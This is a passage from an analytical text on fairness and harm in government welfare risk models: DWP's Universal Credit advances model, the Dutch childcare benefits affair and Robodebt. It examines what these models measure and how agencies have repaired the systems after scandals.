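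Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The city's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, describes two measures to prevent bias in benefits decisions. A second employee checks every decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither measure would reveal whether caseworkers still wrongly flag women more often than men. The city could check this each year without a model by counting wrong flags for each group, as it did before the pilot.

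## Choosing what to monitor after launch

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a short pilot, but the British model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances has been in use since May 2022. DWP publishes some figures on the model's performance. Managers, auditors and MPs judge a system largely by its monitored outcomes, so a harm that DWP does not measure is unlikely to affect whether the model stays in use.

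Without an advance, a new claimant waits five weeks for a first payment. DWP pauses each high-scoring request for an advance until an employee approves or refuses it. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes two safeguards. Employees do not see the score or learn that a case came from the model, and DWP mixes in some low-scoring requests so that they cannot assume every case is suspicious.

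### What DWP counts

In its fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, DWP relies on three results: the model finds fraud about three times as often as checks on a random control group, it saves money, and it delays honest claimants by a median of one day.

The model's hit rate is 2.9 times the control group's. To form the control group, DWP combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it took the same fraction of each, say 1%, which would make the control group resemble all requests. It cannot have taken equal numbers of each, because the model's hit rate would then be at most about twice the control group's, even if no low-risk request was fraudulent. DWP does not publish the hit rates themselves, so the model's could be about 3% against 1% for the control group, or about 60% against 20%. In the first case, about 97 of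 every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, puts the model's savings at £4.4 million over three years. DWP does not know what the model costs because it cannot separate this cost from its other spending on data analysis. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official said the savings came from about 7,000 requests that employees had refused (Schofield, 2025).

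DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud on advances, but Schofield's figures suggest its direct contribution was small. An earlier NAO report estimated the fraud at £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. DWP's estimate had fallen to between £20 million and £85 million a year by 2021–22, mostly before the model was in regular use, and to between zero and £60 million by 2024–25. The model may have deterred some fraudsters, but most of the fall probably came from other controls.

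These ranges are wide because DWP infers them from its broader fraud statistics. Schofield wrote that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances. Its control group could still provide a direct estimate. If employees confirmed fraud in 20 of 2,000 representative requests, the rate among all requests would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.5%. DWP has not published the size of its control group, and it may be too small to give a useful estimate.

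The one-day delay is the median for people the model flagged and an employee then approved. If 60 of 100 people waited one day and the other 40 waited ten, the median would still be one day, but the average would be 4.6. The figure also leaves out people DWP refused by mistake and people who gave up. Still, DWP used to make every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance, so many honest claimants now get their money more easily.

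### Figures for each group

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP tested. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics when they apply. DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have given one other than "prefer not to say", and too few of the people the model flagged had done so.

The rule guards against misleading results. Suppose 60% of flagged claimants answer and 10% of those are Black. The Black share of all flagged claimants could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on the race of those who did not answer. But the 70% threshold is a convention, and if 70% answered, the range would still be 7% to 37%.

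DWP also compared claimants on three characteristics that the law does not count as protected: nationality, whether a couple made the claim, and whether the claimant had reported an illness. In the table, 2.80 means 2.8 times as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
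| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. DWP advises caution about the results for the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of the data. Most people over 66 cannot claim Universal Credit, so those who do are unusual.

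The figure of 49.24 can be used to calculate upper limits that DWP has not published. The model cannot flag more than 100% of the oldest group, so it flagged at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2%, of people aged 35 to 44. By the same reasoning, it flagged at most about 5.7% of those aged 55 to 65. Most claimants in these age groups therefore do not face this check, but the risk is very uneven.

### When both rates move together

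Since the group fairness measures can conflict, DWP had to decide what a good result would look like. It compares how likely each group is to be flagged with how likely those flags are to be confirmed. If both figures are higher for a group, DWP treats this as a sign of a "good" outcome, because the extra flags seem to reflect extra fraud. The same applies if both are lower. If one is higher and the other lower, DWP looks further and may retrain the model.

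By this test, the results were good for couples and people who had reported an illness, consistent for the two youngest groups, and inconsistent for everyone over 45. DWP also promised to reduce the disparity for non-UK nationals.

A model can pass this test and still treat a group badly. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
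| Flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Rightly flagged | 10 | 48 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 32 |
| Fraudulent but missed | 40 | 2 |
| All fraudulent requests | 50 | 50 |

The model flags 2% of group A, and half of those flags are right. It flags 8% of group B, and 60% of those flags are right. Both figures are higher for B, so the model passes a check based on them. But it wrongly flags 3.2% of everyone in group B, compared with 1% of everyone in group A.

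In this example, fraud is equally common in both groups, but the model finds nearly all of it in B and only a fifth of it in A. A higher fraud rate therefore does not explain B's extra flags. DWP's test cannot detect this because it looks only at flagged requests. The department could use its control group to look for missed fraud. If it checked 500 unflagged requests from each group in the example, it would find about 20 fraudulent requests in A and one in B.

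The published figures for young claimants raise the same concern. If *q* is the hit rate for people aged 35 to 44, claimants aged 16 to 24 are wrongly flagged more often by a factor of:

1.67 × (1 − 1.21*q*) / (1 − *q*)

The factor is about 1.6 at a hit rate of 20%, and it stays above 1 unless the hit rate is higher than about 66%. Young claimants passed the test, but they were probably still more likely than the comparison group to face a needless check.

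The test also does not account for the size of a difference. A flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person, almost the same ratio as for the oldest claimants. DWP still rated the result for couples as good because the model had flagged them slightly less often. Flags were right about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which meets the fairness standard that COMPAS's makers defended, but DWP proposed to reduce the nationality disparity anyway. Under a different test, the model could have passed on nationality and failed on couples.

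### A refusal counts as fraud

DWP counts a flag as correct if an employee refuses the advance, even if no later investigation establishes fraud. A refused claimant may have lied, but she may also have missed a message or been unable to find a document in time.

Bias among employees could therefore make the model look fairer. Suppose the model flags 100 requests from UK nationals and 100 from other nationals, and 20 in each group are fraudulent. Employees refuse all the fraudulent requests, but also refuse 4 honest requests from UK nationals and 16 from other nationals. The recorded hit rates are 24% and 36%. A higher rate of flags for other nationals would then pass DWP's test, although the true hit rate is 20% in both groups.

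Hiding the score from employees does not prevent this, because they can still see the claimant's details. DWP also feeds their decisions back into the model, so a wrong refusal can become a training label. To check the labels, the department could remove nationality from a random sample of refused requests and ask a second employee to decide them again, with enough time to contact the claimants.

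### The critics and DWP's replies

DWP has been slow to publish its findings. The parliamentary Public Accounts Committee, drawing partly on evidence from the legal charity Public Law Project, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The charity objected that DWP would not explain how it would decide whether a system was free of discrimination.

DWP analysed the model's fairness in early 2024 but withheld the results, saying only that they raised no "immediate concerns". Public Law Project later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it showed statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP published its first detailed assessment in July 2025.

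Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls on the government to halt any tool with unexplained bias. The civil liberties group says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Pausing the model would cost about £1.5 million a year in direct savings, plus whatever fraud it deters. The direct savings are small compared with £0.8 billion in advances, but DWP might replace the model with checks that delay more people.

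In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of Public Law Project questions whether such modest savings make the model proportionate. Trendall also quotes Amnesty International's warning that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP answered that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that people always make the final decision. DWP withheld information from 17 fields about the model in the government's public record of algorithms.

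DWP says these details could help fraudsters. This is a good reason not to publish the model's inputs or its threshold, since an applicant who knew them could adjust a request to avoid a flag. It is a weaker reason to withhold the hit rate, because a fraudster who learned that, say, 10% of flags were right would still not know how to avoid one.

An outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has reviewed the model with access to some of this information. The IMA protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. The IMA also concluded that the citizens it protects face no greater risk of disadvantage from the model, and it decided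 to take no further action.

Amsterdam found that a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality. DWP's model was 2.27 times as likely to flag non-UK nationals. The IMA may still be right, because DWP's figure does not separate Europeans from other foreigners. The department could settle this by publishing separate figures for Europeans.

DWP promised to retrain the model and then analyse its fairness again. It does not appear to have published a full fairness assessment for 2025–26 by early December 2026. In July, it wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an "effectiveness assessment" of the model, according to the committee's entry for *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A model can become more effective without becoming fairer, so an effectiveness assessment cannot replace a fairness assessment.

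In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share had been upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It listed the department's savings targets and other controls but gave none of the figures he requested.

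The 2026 reply can be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to employees for review, and a review is not a fraud investigation. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, DWP told MPs in 2025 that the advances model was its only machine learning model in use at scale. Someone who read only the 2026 reply would not learn that this model exists.

### A second model, for choosing claims to review

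Four weeks later, International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for "targeted case reviews", in which staff ask claimants for documents to check that their payments are correct. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions.

The review programme is far larger than the checks on advances. According to the NAO, it had covered 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million. It had received £447 million in dedicated funding over three years. A review can save money long after DWP has paid for it, and DWP expects total savings of £13.6 billion by March 2030.

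In 2024–25, staff found something wrong in 20% of the claims they reviewed. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its national statistics, it found errors in 24%. On these figures, targeting found errors less often than random selection. DWP replied that the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. That explanation is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it.

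In the live test, DWP could take 2,000 claims chosen by the new model, 2,000 chosen by its current method and 2,000 chosen at random. The same staff would review all 6,000 by the same rules, without knowing how each claim had been chosen. DWP could then compare the three groups by the sums found, the underpayments found and the number of correct claims that staff disturbed.

If the 20% hit rate applied to all 1.15 million reviews, about 920,000 of them found nothing wrong. Many of those claimants may have sent their documents in a few minutes, but the savings figures don't measure how many struggled.

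### Harms missing from the figures

A report that counts only savings and confirmed flags can mistake some harms for successes. Suppose the imaginary benefits office flags 100 applications, of which 40 have a real problem, and records these results:

| What happened | Applications | What the monthly report counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff found a real problem | 40 | Problem found |
| An entitled applicant gave up | 4 | Problem found |
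| Staff refused an entitled applicant, who later won an appeal | 3 | Problem found |
| Staff approved the application | 53 | No problem |

The report gives a hit rate of 47%, but the true rate is 40%. If each hit counts as a saving of £500, the reported saving per 100 cases is £23,500, of which £3,500 is money the office withheld from people entitled to it.

**Abandoned claims.** DWP's savings can include cases like the four in the second row. The NAO reports that DWP makes an allowance for people who appear to have closed a claim because a check began. Some will be fraudsters who feared discovery, but others may be ill, frightened or unable to find a document. DWP could phone a random sample of people who withdrew, ask why, and check whether they were entitled. It could also count how many successfully claimed again within six months.

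**Successful appeals.** Claimants can appeal against a refused advance through the same route whether or not the model flagged their case, so DWP would need to link each appeal to the original flag to count successful appeals in flagged cases. It should also count refusals followed by an approved request, since a claimant in urgent need may apply again instead of appealing. The fairness analysis uses only one randomly chosen request for each claimant, which is sound for comparing groups but cannot show when a refusal was followed by an approval.

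**Debt.** DWP's *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026) already counts households that repay debts out of their benefit, with separate figures for advances. The charity Child Poverty Action Group reports in *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) that nearly a third of Universal Credit households were repaying an advance. These figures can mislead because an advance is itself a debt. If DWP refuses more requests, debt to the department will fall, even if people borrow from an expensive lender or stop paying rent instead. A short survey three months after each decision could ask about rent arrears, other loans and missed meals.

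**Distress.** Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a claimant whom DWP reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. A man told Big Brother Watch that a review had caused him serious "psychological strain". These accounts cannot show how common the harm is, but they give DWP a reason to find out. It could ask random samples of reviewed and unreviewed claimants a few standard questions about anxiety and sleep, and count how often staff had to call for urgent help. The subject is not too private to study, since researchers at York Law School have spent two years examining claimants' experiences of the reviews with the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* project.

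**Unclaimed entitlements.** DWP already uses sampling to estimate how much money claimants miss through their own mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) includes this sum as relevant to the benefits system's performance. The NAO leaves it out of its legal opinion on the accounts because claimants have no legal right to the extra money until they report the relevant facts. Reviewers could record every missed entitlement they find, and DWP could publish the total beside the overpayments. That total would still leave out people who have never claimed, and DWP would need a household survey or tax records to estimate their number.

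The department's own mistakes need a similar entry. Since 2018–19, the NAO has objected that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring another benefit that DWP itself was paying them. In February 2026, the Public Accounts Committee also told DWP that its plans paid too little attention to staff mistakes (Dunton, 2026, *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*).

DWP could use its control group to find out which of these harms a check causes. People who give up after a flag may have had more problems from the start, so comparing them with everyone else can mislead. But DWP also picks some low-risk requests at random for a check, and the people who made them should, on average, resemble the low-risk claimants it did not pick. If 3% of 2,000 people picked at random withdraw, compared with 1% of those not picked, the check probably caused about 40 of the 60 withdrawals.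 DWP could compare debt and distress in the same way.

The result might not fully apply to high-risk requests, where employees may ask for more evidence. Random checks also delay people whom nobody suspects, so the sample should be no larger than needed to answer the question. DWP already accepts these delays to measure the model's hit rate, and it would learn much more by following the same people for a few months.

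### Collecting data on ethnicity and disability

DWP could test for more kinds of discrimination if it knew more about each claimant, but collecting the data also creates risks for claimants. They already have to give the department details of their income, home, health and relationships. Some may reasonably fear that an answer about ethnicity or disability will affect their claim, reach immigration officials or end up in a later model. A data breach would expose those answers along with the rest of the file. Even a published table may identify someone in a small town if only one or two people there belong to a group.

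If DWP made the questions compulsory, it would have more data but might lose claimants' trust, and some people might give false answers or not apply. If it collected nothing, the privacy risk would be lower but discrimination could continue undetected. The groups most likely to distrust the department may also be the ones whose treatment most needs checking.

A full record for every claimant is not necessary. DWP could ask an independent body to survey 500 people whom the model had flagged and 500 whom it had not. Suppose 20% of the flagged people and 10% of the others are Black. Because flags are rare, the ratio of the odds gives a close estimate of how much more likely the model is to flag a Black claimant:

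(20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25

With samples of this size, the true figure would probably lie between about 1.6 and 3.2, which is imprecise but enough to reveal a serious disparity. The survey would still be misleading if certain kinds of people refused to take part, so interviewers should call back several times, offer interviews in other languages and pay people for their time. The survey would also need larger samples to examine smaller groups, or combinations such as disabled migrants.

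Another option is to estimate ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods, as researchers did for American tax audits. This avoids asking anyone, but people may object to the government guessing their ethnicity without their knowledge, and the guesses are less accurate for some groups. Names and addresses are also of little use for estimating who has a disability.

Whichever method DWP chooses, it can keep the answers away from the people who decide claims. The independent body could hold the answers separately, match them to the model's flags using a code number, and return only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. It could delete the individual answers once it had checked the results. DWP should tell claimants all of this before asking, and publish the findings afterwards so that they can see how their answers were used.

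## Repairing a system after a scandal

An agency that does not measure a harm usually learns about it from an ombudsman, a court or a newspaper. By then people may have lost their savings or their homes, and ministers want a change they can announce quickly. A *reactive fix* is a change that an agency makes to a system to address a harm that has become public. Long official inquiries into two benefit scandals, one Dutch and one Australian, make it possible to compare the decisions that caused the harm with those that officials later changed.

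### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for some low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance, based on the parents' estimate of their income, and settles the account later. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second of two parliamentary inquiries, told MPs that this design had shifted large financial risks onto families. The 2005 law also had no hardship clause to let officials depart from the rules.

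From 2011 the authority focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 it began to score childcare applications with a risk model, which the Dutch data protection regulator describes in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). Developers trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, to produce a score between 0 and 1.

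Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff, who could not see why the model had picked each one. They could withhold payment and ask for documents. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority's benefits director told the regulator that not being a citizen raised an applicant's score but was never enough by itself to make it high. The regulator found this use of nationality discriminatory and unnecessary. Foreigners' entitlement depends partly on whether they live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that.

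The authority's actions after selection did much more damage. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 and each underpay their own share by €240, or 2% of the cost.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
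|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €4,000 |
| Repayment in proportion to the error | €230 | €80 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €11,520 | €4,000 |

The poorer family owes nearly three times as much for the same mistake, because it received more help. If staff had labelled the parents as fraudsters, any debt above €3,000 automatically counted as deliberate or grossly negligent, and the parents could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the results included evictions, divorces and mental illness, and that migrants and people on low incomes were hit hardest.

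Meanwhile, the authority measured its fraud work by the money it recovered, which had to cover the cost of the work. When a family repaid €11,520 because of a €240 shortfall, the authority counted the repayment as a gain but did not count the family's eviction as a loss.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) records that officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families in August 2017, but the authorities treated their case as isolated. Also in 2017, someone alerted the data protection regulator to the use of nationality. The tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. Two years later, the benefits director conceded that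 the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

People often describe the affair as the work of an algorithm. The official reports support a more limited claim.

| Harm | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Higher risk scores for applicants without Dutch citizenship | The risk model |
| A search of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 people | Staff with access to a database |
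| Action against whole groups of parents, in the knowledge that some were law-abiding | The "80/20" enforcement policy |
| Repayment of the full benefit for a small error | The law, as the authority and the courts read it |
| No payment plan for debts above €3,000 | An internal rule |

The number of checks supports the same conclusion. If staff received 100 high-scoring applications a month from 2013 to the end of 2019, the model sent them about 8,400 in total. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, so most of them probably came under suspicion by another route. The estimate is rough because the authority also told the Ombudsman that staff in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8.

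### What the Dutch changed, and redress in 2026

The model stopped using the citizenship indicator in October 2018, before the scandal reached its height. The reason was unrelated to fairness. When the developers retrained the model, the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority attributed this to public information and a better application form, which it said had reduced the number of incorrect applications. If so, ordinary improvements to the service had removed a risk that the authority had treated as a trait of foreigners.

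The most important repair came in October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, stopped supporting "all or nothing" repayment and the government moved to repayment in proportion to the error. This changed what happened to a parent after a mistake, regardless of who had found it or how.

The Dutch data protection regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports, and NL Times' *Data privacy watch dog puts Dutch Tax Authority under increased supervision* (2024) describes five years of closer oversight. But the regulator concluded in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in government since the inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

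Wrongly accused parents receive at least €30,000, and more if they can show greater losses. Officials have finished nearly all the full assessments, according to a government letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional damages are moving much more slowly. Parents can list their losses on a government website, which can lead to an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. After years in which officials would not listen, it is unsurprising that four in five choose the foundation, a figure reported in Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

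In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month for the government to meet its goal of making an offer to everyone eligible by the end of 2027. Over the 15 months from then until the deadline, the current pace would complete about 4,500 cases and the required pace about 10,000. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill that would set clearer steps and deadlines for the support that municipalities give to parents.

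Money also cannot repair all the harm. Child protection services placed some of the affected families' children in care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government is not reassessing all of those files for now, although it had promised to. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) asks the government about the ruling.

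### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a single figure for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported.

This works only for someone who earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income.

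| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Average used by the scheme | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings while on benefits | Not on benefits | A$1,000 |

In a simplified version of the real rule, benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Under this rule, the scheme calculates that the department overpaid the recipient by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, it demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

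Before Robodebt, staff sometimes used averages, but the department also investigated discrepancies itself and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, it left most of that work to claimants and went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The algorithm produced false debts, and policy decisions determined how many people received them and who had the burden of proof.

The 2015 federal budget included expected savings of more than A$1 billion. Every debt the department raised, real or not, brought it closer to that target. The figures did not show how many people paid because they were frightened or could not find their records.

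In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Around the start of 2017, claimants, journalists and a campaign called #NotMyDebt made the problem public. From that year, members of an appeals tribunal found some of the debts unlawful, but the government did not appeal, and those decisions stayed largely out of public view. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, which officials never had finalised. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

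The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it. The government refunded this money and agreed to a settlement of A$112 million. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

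The commission's evidence about what officials had known led to a second settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. Divided equally among 433,000 people, the two settlements come to about A$1,360 per person before legal costs, in addition to the refunds. Dutch parents receive at least €30,000. Most Robodebt debts were smaller than those of the Dutch families, but even a small debt can seriously harm someone living on benefits.

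After the Australian government gave up on Robodebt and its income averaging, another unlawful calculation continued for a year, until December 2020. When a payslip covered days in two reporting periods, the department had long spread the wages evenly across them, a method called income apportionment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2023 that this method was also unlawful.

### What each repair changes

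After a scandal, agencies tend to choose from a short list of repairs. The table relates each repair to decisions made earlier in a project.

| Repair | What it alters | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a variable | The facts that feed the score | The target, the labels and the treatment of people flagged |
| Reweight the training data | How much each past case counts | What the label means, and what a flag leads to |
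| Retrain on newer records | The past cases | The target and the objective |
| Retrain on a new target | The outcome that the model predicts | The number of places and the action staff take |
| Add human review | Who makes the final decision | Who comes up for review, and the rules the reviewer applies |
| Publish a register | Who can find out about the system | Every choice that the register describes |
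| Compensate | The losses of people already harmed | The system itself |
| Withdraw the model | Whether to predict | The goal, the rules and the penalties |

Dropping a variable appeals to agencies because it is easy to explain, and it can matter legally even if the list of flagged people hardly changes. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason can be legal. Similarly, a parent has a right not to have her citizenship held against her, whatever the effect on error rates.

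A chapter by van Schie and colleagues lists Dutch systems that used ethnicity or nationality, including the Leefbaarometer, a map that rated how "liveable" streets were, partly by their residents' migration backgrounds. Officials used it to justify barring certain people from social housing in areas with low ratings. The current version leaves out migration background, which corrects the map but does not settle whether a street's rating should affect who may rent there.

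"Retraining" a model can mean changing the records it learns from or changing the outcome it predicts. DWP's promise to retrain its advances model did not include a new target, so employees' refusals may still count as fraud. The makers of the American hospital software tested replacing cost alone with a combination of health and cost, which changed what a high score meant. An agency that announces a retrained model should therefore specify which it changed.

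A register helps only with the systems it lists. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration leaves out algorithms taken directly from the law, such as the formula for the amount of tax someone owes. This is understandable because the law is already public. But the "all or nothing" rule was also a reading of a law, and a program that applied such a rule might never appear in the register, even though it could do more damage than a risk score.

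Compensation can change an agency's behaviour if the agency subtracts the cost from the savings it reports. If the money comes from a separate fund, the enforcement team's results look as good as before.

### Whether human review works

Human review is probably the most common promise after a scandal, but the Dutch system had it from the start and it did not protect the parents. An employee examined every application the risk model selected. These reviewers could not see why the model had selected an application, and the rules let them treat a small omission as fraud.

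The best close observation of reviewers at work comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where Wildeman and three co-authors obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in which child welfare workers discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and those with the score looked at it only after their first discussion.

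In two cases, a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other) led workers to take further action on a report they had meant to close. Across the sample, the researchers found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

The workers never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. When a score differed from their judgment, their criticisms of the tool were sometimes mistaken. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although the model did not use criminal records. The screen also showed the percentage of children placed in care at each score, but the workers discussed only the score.

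This finding gives mixed support for human review as a repair. A reviewer who overrules a score can protect a family from the model's mistake. But if the reviewer has the same bias as the model, the score will look right and nobody will examine it. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers were filming them.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a stronger effect from a larger experiment, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who had access to a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for other children. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

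The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Supervisors in Northampton were choosing which cases needed closer attention, and a ranking is useful for that, whereas the Colorado teams had to say yes or no and had already formed a view. Some of the fall in later reports could come from the foster placements themselves, even if the children were no better off, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report.

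Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared 121 counties in eight American states and found that using risk models during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by only around 1% on average. The reductions were concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. This is evidence against the claim that such tools always increase state intervention in minority families, although a confirmed finding is itself a decision by staff.

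Human review can also undo a fairness repair. Suppose developers adjust a bail score until it recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges then release 15 of the 30 in the first group and 5 of the 30 in the second, so the courts detain 15% of one group and 25% of the other. Selbst and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a fair result without including the judge's behaviour in the analysis. An agency that adds reviewers should therefore record how often they overrule the score for each group, and in which direction.

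### The critique of reactive fixes

Critics argue that a reactive fix addresses the publicised harm but keeps the goal that produced it. One explanation, from Selbst and colleagues, is that computer scientists learn to draw a boundary around a problem and ignore what lies outside it. At first the boundary contains only the model, and success means accurate predictions. After complaints about bias, researchers widen it to include the data, so they can compare groups and adjust the records. The boundary usually still excludes the people who act on the score and the penalties they impose.

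"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" calls this the *framing trap*, and it fits the Dutch case well. The citizenship indicator was useful within the first boundary as long as it improved predictions. It was discriminatory within the second and had to be removed, but neither boundary included the demand for €11,520.

The paper describes four more traps:

- The *portability trap* is to move a tool to a new setting as if the setting made no difference. A standard correction for bias may rest on assumptions that hold for loans but not for welfare.
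- The *formalism trap* is to treat fairness as a formula, when it also depends on procedure and context and remains open to political dispute.
- The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the best answer involves technology at all.

The computer scientist Ben Green makes a more political argument in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020). Many American reformers supported risk scores for defendants to reduce both prejudice and the number of people in jail. Green replies that a score changes how courts justify detention without challenging the practice of detaining people for what they might do. He adds that it presents risk as a trait of the individual, which draws attention away from policing and poverty. On this view, a fairer score can make things worse because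 it gives an unjust practice scientific authority. Whether that happens is partly an empirical question. If a court adopts a score and then detains far fewer people, the reform has done some good even if the court still justifies detention in the same way.

Van Schie and colleagues place Rotterdam's fraud model in a history of Dutch welfare policy that, from the 1970s on, increasingly tied support to work and judged mothers by how closely they matched an ideal of the family. Scrapping or correcting the model would leave that ideal in place. They also criticise the ethics checklists that Dutch officials now use, two of which came from their own university, for largely leaving out who has held power over whom. Whether the model scored a particular person highly depended on statistical patterns in the city's records, so this history alone does not explain individual scores.

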